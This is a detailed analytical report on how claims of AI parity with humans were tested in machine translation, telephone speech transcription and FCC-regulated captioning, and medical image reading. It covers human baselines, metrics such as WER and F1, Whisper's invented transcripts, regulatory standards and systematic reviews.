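| Year | Direction | Rank of human translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 |
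| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 |

Where two ranks appear, WMT tested two human translations. Ranks can overstate a machine's lead, because when a dozen or more systems compete, one may come first partly by luck. Luck could explain why the human translation came second in Japanese to Chinese, but not why human translations came sixth, eighth or ninth elsewhere. By 2023, most systems ranked above the human translation in Chinese to English, the language pair in Microsoft's claim.

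For the broader 2025 contest, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human evaluations for 15 language pairs, including English into Czech, Korean and Maasai. The human translation was in the top group for six pairs, and at least one machine did better than it in the other nine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was the strongest system, leading the other models in 14 pairs.

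The main criticisms of Microsoft's test do not explain these results. In 2025, WMT used professional raters, texts in their original language and documents with many paragraphs, and it picked especially difficult documents for three of its text types. The newer systems could also translate a whole document at once, so they no longer had to choose a name for an app again in every sentence.

Doubts about the human baseline remain. In the contests from 2022 to 2024, raters marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair. Some of those errors were trivial, but judging by these figures, WMT's translators probably also varied in skill or care. A system that beats one commissioned translation may still lose to an expert who has time to revise, as the two German-English translators of 2019 showed.

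In 2025, speech was the hardest type of text for the systems, and literary text was the easiest. Speech was probably harder because the systems received automatic transcripts with mistakes in them, although they could also use the original recordings. The people translating from Czech worked from hand-corrected transcripts. The English literary source was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and WMT had applied its filter for difficult documents to news, speech and social media but not to fiction, so the literary result does not show that machines can translate great novels. In separate tests, leading systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, complex language, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

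Automatic scoring is cheaper than hiring professional raters but a poor substitute. In 2025 a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human raters then placed it well below the best systems. Many automatic scores measure how closely a translation matches a human reference, which is a problem when the reference is worse than the translation. Kim and colleagues replaced names in reference translations with wrong ones, and none of the automatic measures they tested reliably detected the errors. The wrong names reversed the ranking of up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems.

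The 2026 contest covered 23 translation directions (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*). Its organisers call their human evaluation "contrastive", which in *Contrastive ESA* (2026) means judging several translations at once. Läubli's and Toral's teams had also asked raters to compare versions side by side.

WMT uses texts that raters can judge without specialist knowledge, such as news, social media posts, stories and school exercises, but not patient leaflets or patents. A machine's lead at WMT is therefore only indirect evidence for relaxing the American rule on health translations or for calling patent translation "high quality". Either decision would need a test on the kind of document concerned, with raters who know the subject as well as both languages.

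## Transcription: benchmarks and telephone captions

Researchers can score a transcript by counting its errors against the words the speaker said, instead of asking people to rate it, but they still need a human score for comparison. Microsoft and IBM each measured one for telephone conversations, within six months of each other, and got different results. Microsoft's claim of parity is much stronger against its own figure than against IBM's. The American communications regulator has faced the same comparison in practice. Since 2018 it has allowed software to caption phone calls for people with hearing loss without a human captioner, and in January 2026 it was still asking the public how to measure the captions' quality.

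### Two human error rates for the same calls

Switchboard is a collection of recorded American phone calls in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. It became a standard test of automatic speech recognition (ASR) because casual speech is full of hesitations, self-corrections and half-pronounced words. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that the word error rate (WER) of leading systems fell from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000 and 8.0% in 2015. It puts the human rate at about 4%. Researchers had cited that figure for years, but Microsoft's team found that its only source was a "personal communication".

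To get a better figure, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues used a test set from NIST, the US standards institute, in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). It contains about two hours of Switchboard calls and an hour and a half of CallHome, in which people talk freely with friends and relatives. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription vendor every week, and the researchers added the test calls to one week's batch without comment. One transcriber typed each recording and a second corrected the transcript. Their word error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, while Microsoft's system scored 5.8% and 11.0%.

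The Switchboard part has about 21,400 words, so the system's lead there was roughly 20 words. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, reported that the human and machine error rates did not differ significantly. As with Microsoft's later claim about translation, the lack of a significant difference does not establish equality, and the researchers had set no margin in advance.

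The vendor's figure reflects routine professional work, which is a sensible baseline for a company deciding whether to replace its vendor. But the transcribers heard only what the system received, which was short, separate clips from one side of each call. Someone who hears the whole conversation can often work out an unfamiliar name or a mumbled reply from what comes later. The researchers did make one adjustment in the humans' favour, changing the vendor's formatting by trial and error until it matched the reference transcripts' conventions.

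IBM thought the 5.9% human error rate looked high. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), three people transcribed the same calls independently and a fourth, more senior transcriber checked their work. IBM's vendor chose all four for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions behind the reference transcripts. The vendor estimated that each hour of audio took 12 to 14 hours to transcribe and up to two more to check.

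| Transcript | WER on Switchboard | WER on CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

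IBM took the second transcriber's checked work as the human standard because it had the fewest errors on the test itself. IBM concluded that its system had not reached parity with this best-expert baseline. If it had used the average of the three transcribers' unchecked work, the human error rate on Switchboard would have been 5.7%, and IBM's system would have made fewer errors. The choice makes no difference on CallHome, where even the unchecked work of all three transcribers had fewer errors than either company's system.

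Most of the disagreement about CallHome comes from small words that Microsoft's vendor left out. Its transcribers dropped "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber dropped them 20 and 18 times. IBM's transcribers could hear the entire conversation, which Stolcke and Droppo suggest may explain their lower error rate. Microsoft's claim of parity on CallHome therefore held only against people doing routine transcription from fragments of a conversation. The claim is still arguable on Switchboard, because the machine's error rate fell within the range of IBM's transcribers before their transcripts were checked.

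The human error rate could fall further if more people worked on each call or conferred about the hard parts, so, as Stolcke and Droppo point out, someone has to decide how much human effort to count. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that people also produced the reference transcripts. On a similar set of calls, very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and quick ones on 9.6%. So when error rates are near 5%, some of the counted errors are probably places where the reference is wrong or the speech is ambiguous. IBM's transcribers may also owe part of their lead to having learned the reference's conventions.

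IBM also questioned the machines' results because 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the recordings used to train the systems, which could have learned those voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this and found that Microsoft's system had a WER of 7.5% on the four new speakers and 5.9% on the familiar ones. But human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same gap, with 7.7% and 6.0%. The new speakers were probably just harder to understand, although four speakers are too few to rule out a modest advantage from familiarity.

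### Similar mistakes, with one exception

Stolcke and Droppo found that people and the machine made mostly similar mistakes in Microsoft's test. Speakers who were hard for the machine to transcribe were usually hard for people too, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. Both mainly confused or dropped short words such as "a", "is" and "it".

The exception was "uh", which the system often transcribed as "uh-huh". It made this mistake 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, while the human transcribers made it four and five times. "Uh" usually means that someone is still thinking, and "uh-huh" that they are following or agree, so in a transcript of testimony the mistake could make a hesitating witness appear to answer yes.

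At a speech technology conference, the researchers also showed attendees the reference transcript alongside a human and a machine version, and asked them to tell the human version from the machine's. Attendees chose correctly in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, which is consistent with guessing. They saw only text, because the audio playback did not work, and most had some background in speech processing. The test was informal, but it suggests that the machine's errors on these calls were not obviously stranger than a person's.

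### Speakers whom the average hides

The average error rate on Switchboard is a poor guide to how well a system transcribes speakers whose English differs from most of the training data. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems on more than 2,000 matched recordings of Black and white Americans. The error rate was roughly twice as high for the Black speakers, according to the summary in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026). The gap was just as wide when both groups said identical phrases, so Koenecke's team attributed it mainly to how the systems processed sound rather than to unfamiliar vocabulary or grammar.

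Systems have improved a great deal since then, but a 2026 audit by Metzger and colleagues, cited by Mojarad and Tang, found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking. The audit covered 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and used eight collections of recordings.

Mojarad and Tang's own experiment helps explain why better averages may not solve the problem. They ran five systems on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers and looked at two common features of African American English: dropping the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" becomes "tes'", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while the dropped consonant mainly affected the word it belonged to. When both occurred together, the combined effect was the sum of the separate effects. Larger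 or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors linked to each feature did not consistently decrease.

If software transcribes some groups of speakers less accurately than others, that does not prove a human transcriber would do better. Philadelphia court reporters also struggled with African American English when researchers tested them. Only a test in which people and software transcribe the same dialect recordings could show which is more accurate.

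### Sentences that nobody spoke

Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, can also write fluent sentences that nobody said. In a 2024 study, Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. The researchers classed 38% of the inventions as harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. Inventions were more common for people who paused for longer, which is a symptom of aphasia.

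WER is barely affected by invented text. An invented ten-word passage in a 1,000-word transcript adds one percentage point, the same as ten misspelt names. If a recording contains no speech, WER cannot be calculated because the reference has no words, so researchers instead count how often a system produces any text.

Measured rates of invented text vary widely with the test audio. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a finding by Barański and colleagues that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) reported a rate of 86.9% for the same version on their test set. Neither figure indicates how often Whisper invents text in ordinary use, where most recordings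 are mainly speech.

Newer systems from other developers have the same fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three speech recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR, produced text for between 25% and 29% of noise-only files. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%, on a set of files that its developers had compiled.

Developers can reduce the problem considerably. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal signals while it was running and cut the rate for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version, produced no harmful inventions on the AphasiaBank recordings that Koenecke's team had identified, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. A court or hospital that buys "Whisper" would need to know which version it is getting.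 It would also need a separate test on silence and noise, where the human standard is very high because a typist would presumably write nothing.

### The FCC lets software replace captioners

Since 1990, American law has required telephone companies to support relay services for people with hearing or speech disabilities. According to the *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), these services must let people communicate in a way "functionally equivalent" to an ordinary voice call, and the FCC must make them available "in the most efficient manner". One such service, internet captioned telephone service, lets people who can speak but have trouble hearing on the phone read captions while they listen to the other person. A fund financed by phone companies pays the captioning providers by the minute.

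Until 2018 a human "communications assistant" helped produce telephone captions. Often the assistant repeated the other person's words into speech recognition software trained on the assistant's own voice, then corrected mistakes if there was time. The human baseline was therefore often a person working with software.

In June 2018 the FCC ruled that providers could use software alone to caption calls. The Federal Register's *IP CTS Modernization and Reform* (2018) gives its reasons. Automatic captions can appear sooner, nobody else has to listen to a private call, and the service can continue when a storm closes a call centre. They also cost much less. Use of the service had grown from about 29 million minutes in 2011 to 362 million in 2017, while the revenue base that paid for it was shrinking. The FCC considered software a viable alternative to people because of these advantages and its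 improved accuracy, and it read the law as neutral about how providers produce captions.

The law requires captioned calls to be "functionally equivalent" to a hearing person's phone call, which is a harder standard than matching a human captioner. Software could match human captioners and still fall short of this standard if the captioners make so many errors that their users cannot converse normally. In practice, the FCC has mostly judged software against the human-assisted services already on the market, so the standard has worked much like a parity rule.

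### Certification without an accuracy score

The FCC approves automatic services one provider at a time. Applicants have to meet its minimum standards, which included numerical targets for some things, such as answering 85% of calls within ten seconds, but not for accuracy. Captions had to be verbatim and "competent" in typing, grammar and spelling.

The first three companies received conditional certification in 2020, and ClearCaptions followed in April 2021. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) on ClearCaptions describes the evidence. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that runs a National Test Lab for the FCC, places test calls and measures the captions' accuracy and delay. The table gives the range of error rates that the FCC reported for each company and for the human-assisted services it compared with ClearCaptions.

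| Service | WER in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| MachineGenius, software only | 2.7% to 8.2% |
| Clarity, software only | 6.3% to 35.9% |
| InnoCaption, software only | 4.2% to 12.0% |
| ClearCaptions, software only | 3.5% to 14.8% |
| Human-assisted services | 8.9% to 19.5% |

The ClearCaptions figures are median error rates for different kinds of call. The human-assisted figures are averages of several providers' medians. They are well above the 5% to 8% that IBM's checked transcribers achieved, probably partly because a captioner must keep up with a live call and cannot replay it. The captioners and IBM's transcribers also worked on different calls.

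The software was also faster. ClearCaptions' median delay ranged from 2.8 to 6.1 seconds across the calls, compared with 5.2 to 17.8 seconds for the human-assisted services. A delay of 17.8 seconds makes normal conversation almost impossible, so the FCC's argument about speed is strong.

Clarity's highest error rate, 35.9%, is harder to defend. It amounts to more than one error for every three words spoken and is nearly twice the highest rate for human-assisted captions. The FCC still granted the company conditional certification. Because its rules set no maximum error rate, the FCC did not have to say whether 35.9% was acceptable.

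The laboratory's results for ClearCaptions came from only five call scripts. Repeating a script shows how consistently a service captions that conversation, but adds little about how it captions others. ClearCaptions' own test has the same weakness, because its 600 calls used only ten scripts, each with 30 automatic and 30 human-assisted calls. The scripts included different accents, static and background noise. Software had the higher average accuracy on nine of the ten, and the company estimated that an individual call had a 74% chance of being more accurate with software. By that estimate, human-assisted captions would be at least as accurate on about a quarter of calls.

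Consumer groups objected that word error rate (WER) ignores how serious an error is. In response, the FCC cited a test by the consulting firm Cositics that counted errors that changed the meaning of a sentence. On average, the software left out 0.32 vital details, compared with 1.69 for the human-assisted industry, and changed 2.69, compared with 3.56. This is better evidence than WER alone, although the applicant, ClearCaptions, paid for the test.

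The groups objected more broadly that the FCC was approving these services "without first creating technology-neutral minimum standards". They did not oppose ClearCaptions' application, because the FCC had already approved its competitors. The FCC replied, in effect, that waiting would delay a useful technology and that real calls would provide the missing evidence. It limited the certification to two years and required quarterly reports of customers' complaints. But complaints are a weak check on accuracy, because people who cannot hear the other speaker well may not know when a caption is wrong.

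### Six years of work on a metric

The FCC had proposed a numerical standard in September 2020, after approving its first automatic services. Its *Captioned Telephone Services Quality Metrics* (2021) would measure accuracy by WER and delay by the seconds between a spoken word and its caption. It would count only captions that arrived within the permitted delay, so a provider could not improve its score with late corrections. Test calls would have to include a range of accents, dialects and levels of sound quality, and captioners should not be able to recognise them as tests.

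The proposal did not include a maximum error rate. The FCC asked whether to base one on what users need for a natural conversation or, to save time, on what providers already achieved. The second option would set the standard at parity with the current market, whatever its quality. If most providers switched to similar software, a fault they shared would become part of the benchmark.

Nearly four years later there was still no agreed standard. MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024) is the work of a group that included providers, researchers and organisations representing deaf and hard-of-hearing people. It found that nobody was measuring captioned telephone services against standards for accuracy, delay or effective communication. The group agreed unanimously that future thresholds should apply equally to people and software. It also agreed that the quality needed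 for functional equivalence "may not be achievable today", so parity with existing captioners might not satisfy the law.

The group recommended using WER until something better was available, even though it weights every error equally. In the group's example, dropping "am" from "I am not allergic to penicillin" does little harm and dropping "not" reverses the meaning, but both captions have a WER of 17%. The NER model, which Canada uses for live television captions, deducts a quarter of a point for a minor error and a full point for a serious one. Under that model, the first caption would score (6 − 0.25)/6, or 96%, and the second (6 − 1)/6, or 83%.

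These weighted scores better reflect what matters to the caller, but two judges may disagree about which errors are serious, and paying people to classify thousands of errors is expensive. WER is cheaper and produces the same result every time. One member, the Global Alliance of Speech-to-Text Captioning, opposed relying on WER alone. The group did not survey a large sample of users, which it called a significant weakness.

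Privacy makes automatic captions attractive, but it also makes them harder to test realistically. MITRE's group wanted the test calls to resemble real ones, with the right mix of family chats, business calls and medical appointments. But privacy rules severely limit what anyone can learn about the calls people actually make, so it is difficult to check whether a laboratory test matches them.

### The petition for a human option

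In May 2024, organisations representing deaf and hard-of-hearing people asked the FCC to let every user switch to a human captioner during a call. In September, they defended the request in TDIforAccess' *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (2024). They argued that a user can choose a different provider for the next call, but not during a call that has gone wrong. People in places such as prisons and emergency shelters may have no choice of provider.

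They also argued that averages hide bad calls. Suppose software captions 90 calls with 98% accuracy and ten with 68%, while a human captioner manages 93% on all 100. The software's average is 95%, two points higher than the captioner's, but ten people get captions with about one word in three wrong. ClearCaptions told the FCC that 89% of the automatic calls it had evaluated in June 2021 were 95% accurate, which suggests that about one call in nine was less accurate than that.

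By then ClearCaptions, whose tests had favoured software on nine scripts out of ten, was also telling the FCC that ASR alone was not ready to handle every call. It said that dialects, accents, noise or non-standard speech could cause trouble, and that calls with these features should go to human assistants. It opposed the petition anyway, because it wanted its own system to decide when to transfer a call and thought some users would find the choice confusing. Nagish, which relies on software, objected to the cost of setting up call centres. Three companies that employ human captioners supported mid-call switching, and one of them, CaptionCall, was willing to explore selling human captioning to competitors that had none.

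TDIforAccess and its partners replied that users are in the best position to notice when captions fail. Users can notice garbled captions, but they are less likely to notice the errors that MITRE's group called "invisible", which change the meaning but still read naturally. Someone who reads "I am allergic to penicillin" in an incorrect caption has no reason to ask for a human captioner. The option to switch to one would therefore help most on calls where the captions are obviously wrong. For invisible errors, the FCC would need tests that count changes of meaning.

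The organisations also said that in its 2018 ruling the FCC had approved an immature technology without the usual public consultation and had relied on a single, flawed MITRE study. They wanted the FCC to stop certifying software-only providers until it had settled the question of a human option. The FCC had already conceded part of their case in July 2024, writing that human-assisted captioning might be essential for "a substantial portion" of calls. It set separate payment rates to keep human captioning available.

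### What the FCC pays for, and what it still asks

By January 2026 the FCC was more confident, writing in its notice that automatic captions are often nearly as accurate as human ones, or more accurate, and that they are faster and cheaper. In the supporting footnote, it states only that tests generally show software meeting or exceeding the combined results of existing providers on "speed or accuracy", so some of those results may concern speed alone. It cites four certifications from 2024, all conditional.

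The FCC had also extended automation to a second service, internet protocol (IP) relay, in which users type and read instead of speaking and listening. In late 2024 it certified InnoCaption and Nagish to run it with no human involved. Errors are likely to matter more in relay, because most relay users depend entirely on the text, while most users of captioned telephones can partly hear the other person. The FCC asked in its notice whether relay should therefore have a stricter accuracy standard.

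The payment rates give providers different incentives in the two services. These were the rates for the funding year in progress in January 2026.

| Service | Who produces the text | Payment per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Captioned telephone | Human-assisted | $1.40, plus a possible supplement |
| Captioned telephone | Software only | $1.05 |
| IP relay | Human-assisted or software only | $2.197 |

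Automatic captions cost the fund 35 cents a minute less than human-assisted ones. At these rates, switching all 362 million minutes of 2017 to automatic captions would have saved about $127 million. In IP relay, the fund saves nothing when a provider replaces its assistants with software, and the provider keeps the whole difference in cost. Some companies offer both services in one app, and the FCC worried that they might bill ordinary captioning at the relay rate, which is more than twice the captioning rate.

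In the notice, the FCC proposed rules and asked for comments but did not set a maximum error rate. It asked who should run the tests, how often, and what should happen to a provider that fails. It also asked whether to require a human option in every relay service. T-Mobile was then the only company the FCC listed as offering human-assisted IP relay. If T-Mobile stopped, users whose calls the software can't handle would have no human-assisted service to use, and the FCC would have no working human service to compare the software with.

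## Medical imaging: comparisons on stored cases

Hospitals keep scans for years, so researchers can test software on images from patients whose diagnosis is already known. In a reader study, radiologists and a program interpret the same stored images, and researchers score both against a reference standard such as a biopsy result. In a related design, researchers run the program on old scans and compare its results with the decisions radiologists made at the time. Most claims that AI matches radiologists come from studies that use one of these two designs.

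In a reader study, radiologists and the program read the same stored cases, often with extra cancers added, and a bad program harms no patients. But the radiologists usually work without the patient's history or earlier scans, with cancer more common than in the clinic and no consequences for a mistake. Gur's team found that radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the reader study. These conditions usually affect the program less, because many programs use only the current image.

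Radiologists made their original decisions with the patient's history and earlier scans, and knew that those decisions would affect her care. Comparing the program with these decisions is therefore more realistic, but it can favour the radiologists. A woman whom the radiologist called back had further tests, which may have found a cancer. If only the program would have called her back, she had no further tests, so the program's flag counts as a false alarm unless a cancer appears later. Following patients for longer reduces this bias, but it also adds cancers that were too small to see, or did not exist, at the time of the scan, which lowers the measured sensitivity of both the program and the radiologists.

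### CheXNet and the meaning of pneumonia

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, reported that their program detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The program and four Stanford radiologists, who had 4 to 28 years of experience, each labelled the same 420 X-rays. The researchers had no independent record of which patients had pneumonia. They scored the program and each radiologist against each of the other four in turn, and averaged the results.

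Their measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged films that are diseased) and sensitivity. When one reader's labels serve as the truth for another, it reduces to

F1 = 2 × (films both readers flagged) / (films A flagged + films B flagged)

If A flags 60 films, B flags 40, and they have 20 in common, the F1 score is 40/100, or 0.40. The score is the same whichever reader counts as correct, so in this study it measured agreement.

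CheXNet scored 0.435, and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The difference was statistically significant, but its 95% interval, 0.005 to 0.084, only just excluded zero. The best of the four radiologists scored 0.442, slightly above CheXNet.

Scoring the radiologists against the program's own labels helped them, although it looks unfair. The published averages imply that the radiologists' agreement with one another was about 0.37, lower than their agreement with CheXNet. A program trained on nearly 100,000 films may have learned something close to an average opinion, which would differ less from each radiologist than the radiologists differ from one another. That is impressive, but it does not show that the program was better at finding pneumonia, because a program that caught a faint case all four radiologists missed would lose points.

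The labels used to train CheXNet caused a separate dispute. Other researchers had produced them by running software over the written radiology reports. Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist, looked through the images in late 2017 and argued that the labels often didn't match them. Many images labelled as showing a collapsed lung also showed the chest tube used to treat it, so a program could do well by recognising the tube. One of the successes that Rajpurkar and colleagues illustrate is a collapsed lung with a chest tube in place. Bad training labels cast doubt on the program's scores for the 14 conditions in the original dataset, but they don't invalidate the comparison with radiologists, which used new labels.

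A bigger problem for the comparison is that doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from symptoms. A radiologist might call a cloudy patch "infiltration", a less specific term, but call it pneumonia after learning that the patient has a fever and a cough. The four radiologists had no such information. They also had no side view, although Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require one. The study therefore tested whether readers agreed on which frontal films looked like pneumonia, a narrower task than diagnosing it.

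### One mammogram reader or two

McKinney and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's software on mammograms from about 25,900 women in Britain and 3,100 in the United States. In the main comparison, the human baseline was the original clinical decision, made by readers who could consult the patient's history and earlier mammograms, while the software had only the current images. The researchers counted any breast cancer that doctors confirmed within 39 months of the British scans or 27 months of the American ones.

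| Human baseline | Sensitivity: people | Sensitivity: software | Specificity: people | Specificity: software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reader | 48.1% | 57.5% | 80.8% | 86.5% |
| First British reader | 62.7% | 65.4% | 92.9% | 94.1% |

The software did better on all four comparisons, but its lead in sensitivity on the British cases was not significant. The 95% confidence interval for that lead ran from about −3 to +8.5 points, which was enough to pass a non-inferiority test with the five-point margin the researchers had set in advance. On the American cases, the software's lead was significant on both measures. The human readers' sensitivity was far below the 87% that American radiologists reached in the consortium's records, probably in part because the long follow-up added cancers that nobody could have seen.

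American clinics normally use one reader, so the American comparison was with normal practice. British screening uses two readers, and their joint decision found 67.4% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.2% of the healthy women. At the threshold used for the results in the table, the software did worse on both measures. It would have raised about 59 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, compared with 38 for the joint decision.

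McKinney and colleagues still found the software non-inferior to the British readers' joint decision, again with a margin of five percentage points. That margin is very generous for specificity, because unnecessary recalls could more than double, from 38 to nearly 88 per 1,000 healthy women, and remain within it. So the software did at least as well as the first British reader, but its parity with the British process depended on this margin.

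The researchers also simulated replacing most of the second reader's work with the software. If the software agreed with the first reader, that decision stood; otherwise, the simulation used the original joint decision. Overall performance was non-inferior, and the second reader's workload fell by 88%. In a separate reader study, the software outperformed all six radiologists on the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. The software's AUC was 11.5 percentage points above the radiologists' average. This advantage is larger than one would expect from the British comparison, but the six radiologists were reading in the laboratory, and AUC does not depend on choosing a threshold for calling women back.

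A later and much larger test supports the comparison with one reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated version 1.2 of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The software's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%, or about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The software also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a normal result. A flag on a stored image doesn't guarantee an earlier diagnosis, because follow-up tests might have found nothing at the time.

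In that study's simulation, replacing the second reader cut reading time by 32%. Removing 88% of second readings, as in the earlier simulation, would cut it by about 44% if both readings took equally long and settling disagreements between the software and the first reader took no extra time. Time spent on those disagreements may explain some of the difference between the two figures. When the researchers installed the system at screening sites, they had to adjust its threshold because the new data differed from the old.

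### The argument over Google's code

Google did not release the code for the 2020 study. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, wrote that this "effectively undermines its scientific value". Google's paper omitted the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each training step, for two of the system's three neural networks. It also left out the settings for randomly altering the training images. Without these details, other researchers could not rebuild the system and check whether it performed as reported.

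In a published reply, McKinney and several co-authors supplied the missing settings. They pointed out that any researcher could apply for access to the British images, and that another group had already published results from them. They added that Google had no right to share the American images, which belonged to a hospital system. They considered most of the unreleased code specific to Google's computers and of little use to others. They also declined to release the trained model, arguing that people might use it on patients without a regulator's approval, that it might expose private training data, and that developers need a way to earn money from medical technology.

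These are reasonable grounds for not putting a working medical device on the internet, but they don't rule out a controlled test by outsiders. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had suggested giving independent investigators access to the data. They had also asked researchers who cannot share images to publish at least the program's predictions and the correct answers. In its reply, McKinney's group did not respond to this second suggestion. With the predictions, the correct answers and the human readings, anyone could have recalculated the comparison with two readers at a different threshold or with a narrower margin. The test on 115,973 mammograms has since provided better evidence about the software's accuracy than a reconstruction of the 2020 system could have.

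### What was left after the reviews

Three systematic reviews examined how well the wider literature supported claims like these. The first, Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues' *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases from medical imaging* (2019), covered deep learning, the kind of AI behind both CheXNet and Google's software. Of the 82 eligible studies, only 25 had tested their program on data from a separate source, and only 14 of those had compared it with health professionals on the same sample.

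Across the 14 studies, the programs had an average sensitivity of 87.0% and the professionals 86.4%. Specificity was 92.5% for the programs and 90.5% for the professionals. The reviewers considered this equivalent performance, but the 95% interval for the professionals' sensitivity ran from 79.9% to 91.0%, which is too wide to show that the two sensitivities were within a narrow margin of each other. The reviewers also warned that few studies had given the professionals the clinical information they would have at work.

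*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, a 2020 review by Myura Nagendran and colleagues, examined 81 non-randomised studies comparing deep learning with doctors. In 61 of them, the abstract described the AI as at least comparable to the doctors. Only nine studies collected their data prospectively (from new patients as they arrived), and only six tested the AI in a real clinical setting. The reviewers judged 58 of the 81 to be at high risk of bias. The median study had four experts in its human baseline, the same number as the CheXNet study.

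Comparisons on stored cases can include large groups of readers. British mammogram readers regularly interpret standard test sets as part of a quality-assurance scheme. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, used assessments from 1,258 of them as the baseline for a commercial program on 1,200 mammograms. They scored answers by lesion as well as by breast. Breast-level scoring gives credit to a reader who flags the correct breast but marks a harmless spot in it, even though a biopsy of that spot might miss the cancer.

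Karoline Freeman and colleagues looked specifically at breast screening in 2021, in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*. They included 12 studies, covering 131,822 women. None measured the AI's accuracy prospectively in screening practice. The results depended heavily on the design:

| Design | Women | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the original clinical decision | 79,910 | 34 of 36 systems less accurate than one radiologist, and all 36 less accurate than two or more |
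| Radiologists reading a test set in a laboratory | 1,086 | All five systems more accurate than one radiologist |

The laboratory studies were small and at high risk of bias, and they may also have tested better software. But the contrast is what we would expect if radiologists perform worse outside the clinic. The evidence at the time therefore supported, at most, the claim that a few systems matched a single reader. The later British test of Google's software is stronger evidence for that claim than any study available to Freeman's team.

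### General-purpose models and Radiology's Last Exam

CheXNet and Google's mammogram software were built for particular kinds of scan. Researchers have also tested general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots, which accept almost any image. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI cases for *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Each case had a single diagnosis, which was supposed to be identifiable from the image alone. Readers had to name it as specifically as possible, and a partly correct answer earned half a mark. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%, while the best model, GPT-5, scored 30%.

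Three months later, the best score had nearly doubled. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same 50 cases. It scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. The gap between the best model and the radiologists shrank from 53 percentage points to 26.

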